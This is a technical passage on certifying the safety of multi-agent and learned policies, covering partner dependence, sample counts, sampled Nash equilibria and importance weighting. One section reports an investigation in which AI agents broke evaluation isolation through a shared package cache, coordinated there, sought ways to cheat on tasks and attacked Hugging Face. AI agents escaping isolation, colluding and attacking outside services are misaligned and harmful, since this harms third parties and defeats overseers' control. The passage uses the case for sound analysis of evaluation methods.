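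*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses this problem for pipelines of AI agents, where several agents may run on the same base model and correlated failure is a known concern. It points out that practitioners cannot tell from a measured correlation what reliability to certify. It also warns that some correlation statistics, including φ, can rank two systems in the wrong order because their agents fail at different rates. For example, two agents that each fail in 10% of runs, and fail together in 4%, have a φ of 0.33. If one agent fails in 1% of runs and another in 10%, and the first fails only when the second does, φ is only 0.30, even though the overlap is as large as possible.

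### Safe with one partner, unsafe with another

The arithmetic above assumes that the individual probabilities come from the group the operator will deploy. The same policy can have a very different violation probability with other partners.

Suppose two driverless cars approach a junction, one heading north and one heading east. Workshop A trains a pair in which the northbound car always waits and the eastbound car always goes. Workshop B trains a pair to do the opposite. Neither pair ever collides, in any number of runs. But if B's northbound car meets A's eastbound car, both go and they can collide.

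| Northbound car | Eastbound car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A (waits) | A (goes) | No collision |
| B (goes) | B (waits) | No collision |
| B (goes) | A (goes) | Collision every time |
| A (waits) | B (waits) | No collision, but neither car crosses |

Both mixed pairs consist of policies with perfect records. A formula that used only those records would give both pairs the same bound on the collision rate, which would have to be 100% because one pair always collides. More test runs with the old partners would not change this.

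Two theoretical papers prove that software agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property *compositional* if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it alone. It constructs pairs of agents that can send each other numbers. Each agent is safe on every input by itself, but together they request a dangerous program. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal case with three capabilities, one of which is forbidden and requires the other two. For example, if one agent can obtain a password and another can reach the login page, neither can log in alone, but together they can. A diagram that records only links between pairs of capabilities cannot show that logging in requires both.

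These proofs rule out a general theorem by showing that bad combinations exist. They don't measure how common such combinations are among policies people actually train, and the experimental results conflict.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that a racing drone's safety depended strongly on which drones it raced against. The paper's main safety measure is race completion, the share of a race that a drone flies before it crashes. In simulation, drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because they had settled on complementary lines around the track. When each policy raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. Policies trained alone did worse. Identical copies pick the same racing line, so in four-drone races they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first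 gate. In the real-world races, the champion human pilot also did worse with an opponent. He finished all ten of his solo trials but completed only 53% of the course, on average, in five duels against a drone.

Training against many kinds of opponent helped. A policy trained against its own past versions and policies trained with other methods kept its completion rate at about 90% with four drones, the number used in training. With eight drones, the rate dropped to 56%, so a certificate for four drones would not have held for eight.

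*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports almost no partner dependence. The researchers trained simulated drivers from five random seeds, then compared *self-play*, where a policy drives with its own copies, with *cross-play*, where it drives with policies from another seed. For transfers from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, the success rates differed by at most half a percentage point at each of 29 stages of training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) extended the comparison to methods designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. It covered 176 policies from 22 software implementations, half of which its researchers discarded for poor self-play. The remaining policies cooperated about as well with policies from other implementations as with policies from other seeds of the same implementation.

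The results disagree plausibly because lanes and traffic rules give unfamiliar partners a shared convention, while a racing drone can take any line. The driving result is also too coarse for certification. Those policies failed in 11% to 28% of runs, and a change of half a percentage point, negligible at that level, would use up half of a 1% tolerance. An operator has reason to hope that well-trained policies will tolerate new partners but still has to test them together.

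### Counting the combinations

If m policies can each fill either role at the junction, there are m² pairs to test. For a group of k interchangeable robots, where several may run the same policy, the number of possible groups is

C(m+k−1, k).

Ten policies give 55 pairs, 715 groups of four, and 10,015,005 groups of twenty. To certify all 715 groups of four to a 1% tolerance, with a total δ of 0.001, the operator needs 1,342 clean runs of each group, or about 960,000 runs in total. Replacing one of the ten policies creates 220 untested groups of four.

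The operator can avoid most of this work by drawing a new group at random for every run. If deployment draws groups in the same way, 688 clean runs bound the violation probability at 1% with the usual 99.9% confidence, however many groups are possible. But this bound applies to the average over groups, so seven of the 715 groups could crash on every run and the average would still be below 1%. That may be acceptable for robots that meet at random on the pavement and part again, but not for a customer who buys a single group, which could be one of the seven.

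### Certifying a fixed group

When the operator knows exactly which policies it will deploy together, it can treat the group as a single policy and run the whole system. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out this procedure for agents that have different goals. Each agent has a requirement about the course of a run, such as reaching a target without ever colliding, and a threshold q for how often it must succeed. After training, they freeze all the policies, make n fresh runs and record the share p̂ in which the agent met its requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

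√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of p̂, with confidence at least 1−δ. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the distance is 4.3 percentage points.

Suppose a group of policies must succeed with probability at least q. The operator certifies the group if the whole interval lies at or above q and rejects it if the whole interval lies below q. If q falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive, which is not evidence of failure. In one example, from the simulated game Commons Harvest, a player had to have at least a 0.8 probability of collecting an apple without ever getting zapped. The estimate was 0.817 and the interval was 0.774 to 0.860, so the test was inconclusive. If the estimate stayed at 0.817, raising the lower end to 0.8 would take about 6,400 runs. The published figures are also averages over five separately trained groups of policies, so even a conclusive result would have been better evidence about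 the training method than about any one group.

With m requirements, the operator assigns each one a share of δ before the test, such as δ/m. By the union bound, all m intervals are correct together with confidence 1−δ, even if the operator checks every requirement on the same runs. Going from one requirement to twenty widens the interval in the example only from 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points on either side.

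When violations are rare, the exact binomial bound needs far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality, so the operator should use it instead and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

The certificate holds regardless of how the agents learned their policies. Adalat and colleagues explain why the operator still has to run the test when training appears to have settled. Training may converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy, but the agents may still miss their thresholds. When there are several equilibria, the rule used in the experiments selects the one with the highest total payoff, which can favour some agents at the expense of others.

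Sometimes no equilibrium meets the requirement. In one of the pursuit games, a guard had to catch an intruder with a probability of at least 0.3. The researchers calculated that if no agent could gain more than 0.05 by switching policies, the guard would succeed with a probability of at most about 0.18. Further training cannot close that gap, because the gap comes from the game and the requirement.

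A whole-system certificate covers only a fixed group of agents with fixed policies, so it lapses when any agent retrains, even in response to another agent's new policy. It also needs more runs than it would if each agent's result counted as a separate sample. Geles and colleagues report nine crash-free trials from real races between three drones, but they count one trial per drone in each race, so there were three races. With 95% confidence, nine independent crash-free trials would bound a drone's crash probability at 28%, while three crash-free races bound it at 63%.

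### More runs with the same partners

Most robots will also meet partners that the test could not include. The operator must then sample both partners and runs with each partner, and having many of one does not make up for having too few of the other.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same structure for policies that must handle many tasks, each a whole environment with its own dynamics and goals. They draw n tasks at random and run the policy several times in each. The runs in each task give a lower bound on the policy's average performance there, and each bound is wrong with probability at most β. Their theorem uses the number of bounds that fall below the required performance to limit the probability that a new task is one where the policy falls short. This limit, ε, accounts for both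 an unlucky draw of tasks and some wrong bounds within tasks.

More runs per task raise the level of performance that the operator can certify on the tasks already drawn. More tasks increase the share of unseen tasks that the certificate covers. In the limiting case where the operator makes so many runs that it knows the performance on each task exactly, and the policy passes on all n, the theorem reduces to

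(1−ε)^n = δ/(n+1).

ε does not depend on the number of runs per task. At 99% confidence, it is 50% with ten tasks, even after a billion runs on each, 4.8% with two hundred tasks, and 1.1% with a thousand. In simulation, Schnitzer and colleagues compared their certificates with near-exact values from ten million runs per environment. The certificates were correct in every case and usually close to those values.

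The sampled units can be partners instead of tasks. Suppose one in ten cars on the road always goes first at junctions, and an operator tests its own car, which also does, against ten randomly chosen others. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten always goes first. The tests will then show no failures, even after another million runs against the same ten cars.

For an operator who doesn't know which partner comes next, runs with the same partner are correlated, like the earlier test runs in a single neighbourhood. If the correlation between two runs with the same partner is ρ, then m runs with each of n partners estimate the average violation rate about as precisely as

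nm / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand runs with each of ten partners are worth 99 independent runs, and no number of further runs with those partners can raise this above 100.

Schnitzer and colleagues' advice on tasks implies that a bound on the next run with a new partner needs one run per partner, which means 688 runs without a failure, each with a different, independently drawn partner. A robot that will work with one partner for a year needs their other guarantee, which limits the chance of being assigned a partner with whom it performs badly. Repeated runs with each partner do help with this second guarantee. Both guarantees require partners drawn at random from those the robot will meet in deployment. In practice, companies tend to test with the partners available to them, usually their own.

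### 1,200 agents on one message board

The runs discussed so far were separate, even when they shared a partner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a test in which the runs interacted. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 that launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but these agents installed software through a shared package service, and some discovered that they could leave messages in its cache. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

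These 1,200 agents were not independent samples, because the 700 attacks were largely consequences of a few early events. One agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. If the first agent had missed the weakness, the number of attacks might have been close to zero. Treating the agents as independent gives an attack rate of 58% with an exact 95% interval of roughly 55% to 61%. That interval is too narrow, because repeating the whole evaluation could give a very different rate.

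The 1,200 agents are also not a random sample of those launched. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, and many of those had found it while looking for a way to cheat on a task that had mistakenly been made impossible. So 58% is the attack rate among agents that had already broken their isolation. The operator cannot treat agents within this group as exchangeable either, because their behaviour depended on when they reached the board. Those that reached it while the attack was under way joined very quickly.

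By premise 2, agents that can influence one another belong to the same run. The evaluation therefore contains one run with one violation, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval overstates the evidence, since people chose to study this run because it had gone wrong.

Using the same model in every agent would not by itself have caused the problem, because runs of a fixed policy are independent if each draws its own task and nothing passes between them. If several agents get the same task, they are like repeated runs with one partner, and the operator should count tasks, not agents. In this evaluation, some agents with identical tasks found each other on the board and formed teams, so even counting distinct tasks would have overstated the number of independent samples.

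To get real replicates, the operator would have to give each batch of agents its own package service, wipe everything writable between batches, and count batches. It would also have to search the records for signs that one batch had read what another wrote. A 1% tolerance requires 688 batches, which takes far more work than counting agents. A less demanding alternative is to isolate individual agents and verify the isolation afterwards, so that each agent counts as a run again. The bound then applies only to agents that remain isolated in deployment.

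## Guarantees for equilibria computed from samples

A certificate for the whole system no longer holds if any agent changes its policy, and an agent has a reason to change if it could do better for itself. Designers therefore look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. When costs or constraints are uncertain, they have to compute an equilibrium from samples. A different sample could have produced a different equilibrium, so the guarantee has to account for the equilibrium's dependence on the sample, as must a guarantee for a policy chosen from data.

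Suppose m electric cars charge overnight from one local grid. The night has n hourly slots, and each car chooses n numbers, the power it draws in each hour, within the limits of its charger and its need for energy by morning. The price in each hour rises with the cars' total demand. It also depends on the weather and the wider market, which the designer knows only through N past nights. This is a *game*, because what one car pays depends on what all of them do. Fele and Margellos (2019), in *Probably Approximately Correct Nash Equilibrium Learning*, study games in which agent i minimises

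f_i(x) + max (over k = 1, …, N) g(x, θ_k).

Here x lists all the agents' choices, f_i is agent i's known cost, θ_k is the k-th sample (one night of prices), and g is an uncertain cost common to all of them. Each agent prepares for the worst of the sampled nights.

### Feasibility, persistence and compliance

A designer may want to guarantee *feasibility*, meaning that the schedules satisfy the constraints on a new night, such as keeping total demand below the grid's capacity. *Persistence* means that the schedules remain an equilibrium when the designer adds the new night to the sample. *Compliance* means that the cars follow the schedules.

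An equilibrium can persist and still be unsafe. If owners pay nothing for overloading the local transformer, they may all charge in the cheapest hour. New price data might never give any of them a reason to switch hours, even though together they overload the transformer every night.

An equilibrium may also persist when a new sample is added, yet agents may not comply with it once they know the actual conditions. Suppose a car needs 10 kWh and has two hours to charge. On half of the sampled nights the first hour costs 30p per kWh and the second 10p, and on the other half the prices are reversed. Splitting the charge evenly costs £2 every night, while charging in a single hour costs £3 on nights when that hour is the expensive one, so the even split has the lowest worst-case cost. Adding another night of either kind doesn't change this. But an owner who knew tonight's prices would charge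 only in the cheap hour and pay £1.

### Persistence when costs are uncertain

Fele and Margellos bound the probability that a computed equilibrium fails to persist, meaning that it is no longer an equilibrium once a new night is added to the sample. Let γ be the largest value of the uncertain cost g at the computed equilibrium over the N sampled nights. If the cost on a new night is at most γ, adding that night leaves every agent's worst-case cost at the equilibrium unchanged. It can only raise the worst-case cost of the alternatives, so no agent gains a reason to deviate. The equilibrium can therefore fail to persist only if the new night's cost exceeds γ, and bounding the probability that it does is an ordinary scenario problem.

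Their *a posteriori* bound uses the computed equilibrium. The designer counts the samples, d of them, that suffice to reproduce it. With confidence 1−δ, the equilibrium then fails to persist with probability at most ε, where

C(N, d) · (1−ε)^(N−d) = δ/N.

This is the union bound over subsets again. The designer doesn't know d in advance, so the formula divides δ equally among the N possible values. (The theorem also allows unequal shares.)

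Finding a small d by deleting one sample at a time requires running the solver at least N times. Fele and Margellos avoid this by adding a fictitious player that weights the samples to make the uncertain cost as large as possible. If the equilibrium is unique, the samples with positive weight are enough to reproduce it. For costs that depend only on total demand, the equilibrium doesn't have to be unique, as long as all equilibria have the same total demand.

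They tested the bound in simulation with 20 cars, 24 hourly slots, 500 price samples and δ = 0.000001. When four samples determined the equilibrium, it failed to persist for 0.98% of fresh samples, compared with a bound of 8.1%. When nine samples determined it, the failure rate was 1.33% and the bound was 12.1%. The bound held in both cases, but was eight to nine times the observed rate. With 2,000 price samples, the 8.1% bound would fall to 2.4%.

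The *a priori* bound, which is available before the designer draws any data, replaces d in the formula with (n+1)m, or with nm+1 if both parts of the cost are convex in each agent's own choice. In the simulation, (n+1)m is 500, which equals the number of samples, so the bound is 100%. Using nm+1 = 481 gives 99.4%, which is no better in practice. The bound also requires the game to be *non-degenerate*, meaning that the support constraints alone reproduce the equilibrium, and this is hard to check in a game.

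In all the simulations, the number of determining samples was at most n, however many cars there were. A short argument nearly explains this. When the uncertain cost depends only on total demand, all cars receive the same n price signals on any given sampled night. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of lists of n numbers is also a weighted average of at most n+1 of those lists. So n+1 nights are enough to recreate the cars' incentives, and they reproduce the equilibrium if it is unique.

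### Feasibility when constraints are uncertain

When the uncertainty is in the constraints, a designer can certify all equilibria at once. Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2020), in *A posteriori probabilistic feasibility guarantees for Nash equilibria in uncertain multi-agent games*, consider linear constraints, which may link the choices of different agents. Together, the sampled constraints define a region with flat sides, called facets, that contains every equilibrium. A new sample can make an equilibrium infeasible only if it cuts off part of this region. The samples that supply facets determine the region, so the number of facets replaces d in the a posteriori formula.

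The resulting bound holds for any equilibrium the agents reach, whichever algorithm they use to reach it. If the costs are known, an equilibrium that satisfies a new constraint also remains an equilibrium once that constraint is added, because the constraint can only remove alternatives. *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2020) extends the result to curved convex constraints.

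The number of facets can grow with the number of agents. If each car has its own uncertain energy requirement and its own uncertain upper and lower power limits in every slot, the region for m cars and n slots has up to m(2n+1) sampled facets. With 12 slots, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.000001, the formula gives a bound of 6.8% for five cars and 35% for fifty.

When the cars share a limit, by contrast, the number of nights required does not depend on the number of cars. Suppose the total power the grid can supply in a single hour is uncertain, and the designer plans for the lowest of N sampled limits. This is again the calibration of a single margin, so a 1% tolerance at 99.9% confidence requires 688 nights. If each of 12 hours has its own limit, only the lowest sampled limit in each hour matters. The designer can treat the 12 limits as the decision variables of a scenario program, which requires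 about 2,550 nights for the same tolerance and confidence.

### Sample size and the number of agents

When the price is uncertain, applying the scenario theorem directly gives a guarantee that depends on the number of cars. Suppose the cars cooperate to minimise their total cost. The designer chooses nm numbers for the schedules and one for the worst-case cost, so there are nm+1 decision variables and at most nm+1 support constraints.

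Pantazis and colleagues reduce this limit to n+1 in their paper on optimisation. If one car draws 1 kW more at 2 a.m. and another draws 1 kW less, total demand stays the same, and so does the cost of every sampled night. Changes of this kind make up nm−n of the nm+1 dimensions, and no price sample can constrain them. The remaining n+1 dimensions are the n hourly totals and the worst-case cost. The proof requires the optimum to be unique and the uncertain cost to be a convex quadratic function of the hourly totals alone.

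If s is the limit on the number of support constraints, a tighter version of the earlier sufficient condition is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (s−1) ln 2).

For 12 hourly slots, a 1% tolerance and 99.9% confidence, this gives:

| Limit on support constraints | 10 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| nm+1 | 18,018 nights (49 years) | 1,664,935 nights (4,558 years) |
| n+1 | 3,046 nights (8 years) | 3,046 nights (8 years) |

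The exact binomial sum lowers the requirement to about 2,700 nights under the n+1 limit, and to about 1.23 million nights for a thousand cars under the other limit. Even eight years of prices is a doubtful sample, because the distribution of electricity prices is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

In simulations with 500 samples and δ = 0.000001, the bound was 8.85% for every fleet size from 10 to 50 cars. The measured violation rates stayed below it and did not rise with fleet size. The theorem covers cars that minimise a joint cost. In 2020 Pantazis and colleagues were still working on a version for self-interested cars.

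### Learning an unknown game

The designer of a charging scheme knows the form of the game and samples one uncertain quantity, but in other games the designer doesn't know how the agents' actions change the situation. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which two players act simultaneously at each step and the game then moves at random to a new state. The learner knows the states, the actions, the payoffs and the possible moves between states, but has to estimate the probabilities of those moves.

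Such a game may have no exact equilibrium if each player's strategy can depend only on the current state. For any η > 0, however, it has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than η by changing strategy alone. The algorithm is designed to handle games with and without an exact equilibrium.

1. It plays the game repeatedly and counts how often each joint action in each state leads to each next state.
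2. Around each set of observed frequencies it builds a *confidence set* of probabilities consistent with the counts. With high confidence, all of these sets contain the true probabilities at once.
3. It calculates Δ, a bound on how far the estimated value of any fixed pair of strategies can be from its true value. For a game of H steps with payoffs of at most R per step, Δ is RH²/2 times the largest radius of any confidence set.
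4. Once Δ ≤ η/4, it asks a solver for a pair of strategies that is an η-equilibrium under all the probabilities in the confidence sets.

If the solver finds such a pair, it is an η-equilibrium of the true game, because the true probabilities are in the sets. If the solver finds none, the true game has no exact equilibrium in strategies of this type. To see why, suppose it had one. Replacing the true probabilities with any others in the sets changes the value of a fixed pair of strategies by at most 2Δ. The gain from a deviation is a difference between two such values, so it changes by at most 4Δ, which is at most η. The exact equilibrium would then be an η-equilibrium throughout the sets, and the solver would have found a suitable pair. (The argument assumes a solver that never misses one.)

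In a three-step game with four states, four joint actions, payoffs of at most 1 per step, a slack of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the largest radius has to fall to 0.011, which takes about 580,000 visits to each combination of state and joint action. In He and Parker's benchmark of this size, the algorithm needed 5.9 million plays. Their theoretical requirement grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and with 1/η². In the experiments, the measured exponents were 3.94 for the number of steps and 2.11 for 1/η.

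The experiments covered six small games. With a slack of 0.1, the number of plays ranged from 13 million to 244 million. Whenever an exact equilibrium existed, the learned strategies achieved the same value as those of a solver that knew the true probabilities. Cyclic Preferences has no exact equilibrium, and the algorithm correctly reported this in all ten runs. In Hide-or-Run, where players can approach the best result but never attain it, the algorithm returned an approximate equilibrium every time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which makes a report of non-existence reliable but doesn't ensure that the algorithm will always make one.

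When some states are hard to reach, the number of plays needed depends on how the learner explores. In a game that required several coordinated moves in a row, choosing actions at random took 730 million plays, while a strategy that sought out rarely visited combinations took 43 million. This strategy depends on earlier results, so the plays aren't independent, and the proof uses an inequality for dependent sequences instead of the binomial formula. The learner also has to control both players during exploration, which is possible in a simulator but not when the other player is another company's robot.

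The guarantee limits what a player could gain by deviating. It limits the probability of a collision only if the designer includes collisions in the payoff and the resulting equilibrium value is high enough. He and Parker left games with more than two players to future work.

### From computed equilibria to deployed agents

The charging results rely on convexity and monotonicity. Monotonicity restricts how the agents' marginal costs respond to one another's choices, and it implies that any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The junction example violates monotonicity, because either car waiting while the other goes is an equilibrium, but in an equal mixture of the two, both cars go halfway and collide. The a posteriori count needs a rule that always returns the same equilibrium for the same data. Fele and Margellos use convexity and monotonicity to construct such a rule, but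 the count does not need convexity.

The selection rule picks the equilibrium with the smallest norm. For the schedules, this is the smallest sum of squares, including the fictitious player's weights. All the agents must use the same rule. Suppose two cars share a 10 kW supply, and giving either car 7 kW and the other 3 kW is an equilibrium. If each car follows the equilibrium that gives it 7 kW, together they draw 14 kW. The feasibility theorem certifies both equilibria but not this combination. The same can happen if each car uses its own sample of past nights, because they are then solving different games.

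The agents' decisions must also not change the distribution of the uncertain quantity. The price can depend on total demand through a known formula, but if the supplier redesigns its tariff after a thousand cars shift their charging to 3 a.m., the nights sampled before the change no longer represent those after it.

All of these theorems assume that cars follow their schedules. At an equilibrium, no owner gains by deviating alone, but two owners may gain by deviating together, and a faulty charger can deviate whatever the incentives. If the fleet plans to use all of the lowest sampled limit, one car that draws an extra 2 kW can overload the grid on a night when capacity is that low. The designer can hold some capacity in reserve, but working out how much requires data on how often cars depart from their schedules.

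A learned policy usually reaches an equilibrium only approximately. The feasibility guarantee still holds in full if the policy's joint choices satisfy all the sampled constraints, because the bound of Pantazis and colleagues covers every point that satisfies them. The operator can check a schedule against these constraints before using it.

A weaker form of persistence still holds. If no agent can reduce its worst-case cost by more than η, and a new sample's cost is no higher than the sampled worst case, then this remains true after the new sample is added. However, the guarantee based on counting the determining samples applies to the output of a fixed rule, and ordinary training may give a different result when repeated on those samples alone. The developer can instead freeze the policies and draw fresh price samples. If none of 688 fresh samples gives a cost above the old worst case,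 the approximate equilibrium persists when another sample is added with probability at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence.

The developer still has to establish η, which requires an upper bound on what each agent could gain by switching to any other policy. Training one agent with the others held fixed gives only a lower bound, since a better training method might find a more profitable deviation.

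## Reusing old data after a policy change

Suppose the workshop retrains the delivery robot after it has passed its test. The new policy produces different runs, so the old test runs no longer come from the deployment distribution, and premise 4 fails. The operator could make 688 new test runs, but that would put an untested policy on the pavement. Sometimes the operator can correct the old runs instead, because it knows exactly what changed and can calculate how probable each recorded action is under the old and new policies.

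### Importance weighting

At a busy kerb, a robot's old policy waits for a gap with probability 0.9 and sets off at once with probability 0.1. The new policy chooses between waiting and setting off at once with equal probability. Setting off at once breaks the constraint 2% of the time and waiting never does, so the violation probability is 0.2% under the old policy and 1% under the new one. The operator doesn't know the 2% figure but has records of 1,000 runs under the old policy. The robot set off at once in 100 of them and broke the constraint in two.

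The robot sets off five times as often under the new policy as under the old one, so the operator counts each run in which it set off as five runs. This factor, 0.5/0.1, is the *likelihood ratio*. Runs in which the robot waited have a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The two violations count as ten out of 1,000, so the operator estimates the new policy's violation probability at 1% without running the new policy.

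In general, let P_old(z) and P_new(z) be the probabilities of a run z under the two policies, and let ℓ(z) be 1 if the run breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Σ P_new(z) · ℓ(z) = Σ P_old(z) · [P_new(z) / P_old(z)] · ℓ(z),

where both sums go over all possible runs. The left side is the new policy's violation probability. The right side is an average over old runs, in which each run carries its likelihood ratio as an *importance weight*, w(z).

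### Why the other agents cancel

The kerb example has one decision, but a real run has many, and other agents act in it too. At each step t, the robot and everyone around it observe the situation s_t. The robot picks an action a_t, the others pick actions b_t, and the world moves on to s_(t+1). The probability of the whole run is

P(s_1) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · q(b_t | s_t) · T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t, b_t).

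Here π is the robot's policy, q is the rule by which the others respond to what they observe, and T describes the physics. The operator knows π but not q or T. When it divides the new probability by the old one, the starting situation, q and T appear above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for groups in which one or more agents change policy. Each agent that changes policy adds its own factors to the product. The operator needs a record of those agents' actions as well as every agent's movements. With only the movements, the operator would have to average over every action that could have caused them, which requires an estimate of T.

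The cancellation requires only that the other agents respond to the robot's actions with the same probabilities as before. Here, the probability that a pedestrian jumps back *given* that the robot has set off must stay the same. If the new policy sets off more often, pedestrians will jump back more often overall. The old runs in which the robot set off already contain those jumps, and weighting makes these runs count for more.

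q still cancels when a pedestrian becomes wary after a near miss and forgets it by the next run, provided s_t includes the events of the run, because the pedestrian responds to those events by the same rule in every run. The cancellation fails when learning carries over from one run to the next. Suppose that over several weeks people notice that the robots no longer wait and start hurrying across in front of them, which raises the violation rate after setting off from 2% to 4%. The new policy's violation probability is then 2%, but the weighted old runs still give 1%. Adding more old runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. The correct ratio would include a factor q_new/q_old, which the operator can't calculate. The same problem arises if another company retrains its robots in the meantime.

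### Missing actions and long runs

The weighting identity divides by P_old(z), so the old policy must have had some chance of producing every run the new one can produce. If the old policy always waited at the kerb, the data contain no runs in which the robot sets off, and the weighted estimate is 0% however dangerous setting off is. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation leaves such a gap wherever the new policy acts differently. An operator that expects to retrain can prevent this by slightly randomising the old policy before collecting data. Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to its outputs.

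Even when the old policy gives every action some chance, the ratios of new to old action probabilities multiply over a run. If the ratio is 1.2 at each of 50 steps, the run has a weight of 1.2^50, or about 9,100. Weights average 1 under the old policy, so at most one old run in 9,100 can have a weight that large. An operator with 1,000 runs will probably have none. If there is one, it will outweigh all the others combined.

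As a rough rule, n weighted old runs estimate an average about as precisely as n divided by the mean squared weight runs of the new policy. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8, and a run's weight is the product of its ratios, so the mean squared weight is 1.04 for one step and 7.1 for 50 steps. After 50 steps, 688 old runs therefore give about as precise an estimate as 97 new ones. If ten robots switch policy in this way, the product has 500 factors and the mean squared weight is about 330 million, so it would take about 330 million old runs to match the precision of one new run.

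### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal calibration gives the scores of all n old runs the same weight. After a policy change, the runs that the new policy favours should count for more. In *weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, run i counts for a share

w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new)

of the total, where w_new is the weight of the new run. Because the new run's score is still unknown, its share goes to a score of infinity. The margin is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1−ε. With correct weights, this restores the marginal guarantee at tolerance ε. If all weights are equal, the result is the ordinary conformal margin.

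The margin is infinite whenever the new run's share of the total weight exceeds ε. For a tolerance of 1%, the old weights must add up to at least 99 times the new run's weight. This takes 99 old runs if all weights are equal, as in ordinary calibration, but about 900,000 old runs if the new run has a weight of 9,100. If the operator must estimate the weights, the guarantee also weakens by up to half the average absolute error in the weights.

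### Predicting everyone's path after a switch

The new run's weight depends on actions that the robot has not yet taken. In principle, the operator could calculate the weight of every possible continuation and check whether each one's score falls within the corresponding margin. But the positions of three agents over 12 steps are 72 numbers, which is far too many for an exhaustive search.

MA-COPP, a method by Kuipers and colleagues, avoids the search by giving every continuation the largest weight that any continuation in the prediction region can have. A larger w_new can only widen the margin, so the resulting region contains the exact one. To find this weight, they learn an approximate model of the dynamics and the other agents, run the new policy in it, and keep the highest weight among the continuations that pass the conformal test. The region is too small if these runs miss the true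 maximum. However, finding one continuation with a high weight is enough to include every valid continuation with a lower weight.

The region covers the paths of all agents jointly. If every combination of paths in it keeps the robot at least half a metre from everyone, a run that stays in the region is safe. The score is the largest prediction error over all steps, after dividing each error by the number of steps ahead so that distant steps don't dominate.

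In the first experiment, three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one of them switched to a policy with an added bias towards moving down. The target coverage was 95%, meaning that the predicted regions should contain the true path in 95% of cases. MA-COPP reached this target for bias probabilities up to 0.2 but fell below it for larger ones, because the search underestimated the largest weight. Ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the switch, did much worse, and its coverage dropped by up to 20%. MA-COPP also returned infinite regions for up to 6.6% of the test cases. These cases count as successes because an infinite region always contains the true path, but they give the operator no useful information.

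The second experiment used a simulated race between three cars. One car's old policy took a random action with probability 0.2, and its new policies did so more often. The table gives the share of runs in which the region contained all three cars' paths over the next four steps.

| Random actions under the new policy | Old runs, unweighted | Old runs, MA-COPP | Fresh runs of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
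| 30% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

At the largest shift, MA-COPP's average margin was only about 6% wider than the one from fresh runs, and it didn't require running the new policy. But the test was easy, since ignoring the policy change did at most about one percentage point worse than using fresh data. The opponents followed preset lines around the track, so the experiment hardly tested how other agents respond. The search for the largest weight also used the same simulator that generated the data. Kuipers and colleagues report that the regions can become trivial at still larger shifts, and they left those results out of the paper.

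### Choosing how far to move

MA-COPP evaluates a new policy that the developer has already fixed. If the developer instead estimates the risk of many candidate policies from the same old runs and deploys the most aggressive one that looks safe, its risk estimate again suffers from selection bias, because the same data were used to choose the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of policy in the calibration.

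Their method starts from a safe reference policy π_0, whose violation probability is already at most ε, and a new policy π_new that the developer has optimised for performance in any way it likes. Between them lies a family of capped policies:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π_new(a | x), β · π_0(a | x)).

Here x is the *context*, meaning what the agent observes before it acts. The cap β limits how much more probable an action can become than it was under the safe policy, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the robot's old policy at the kerb is the reference, the family looks like this:

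| Cap β | Robot sets off | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 or less (the old policy) | 10% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.33% |
| 1.67 | 25% | 0.50% |
| 5 or more (the new policy) | 50% | 1.00% |

For a tolerance of 0.5%, the best cap is 1.67. The operator can't see the last column, so it has to choose β from the old runs.

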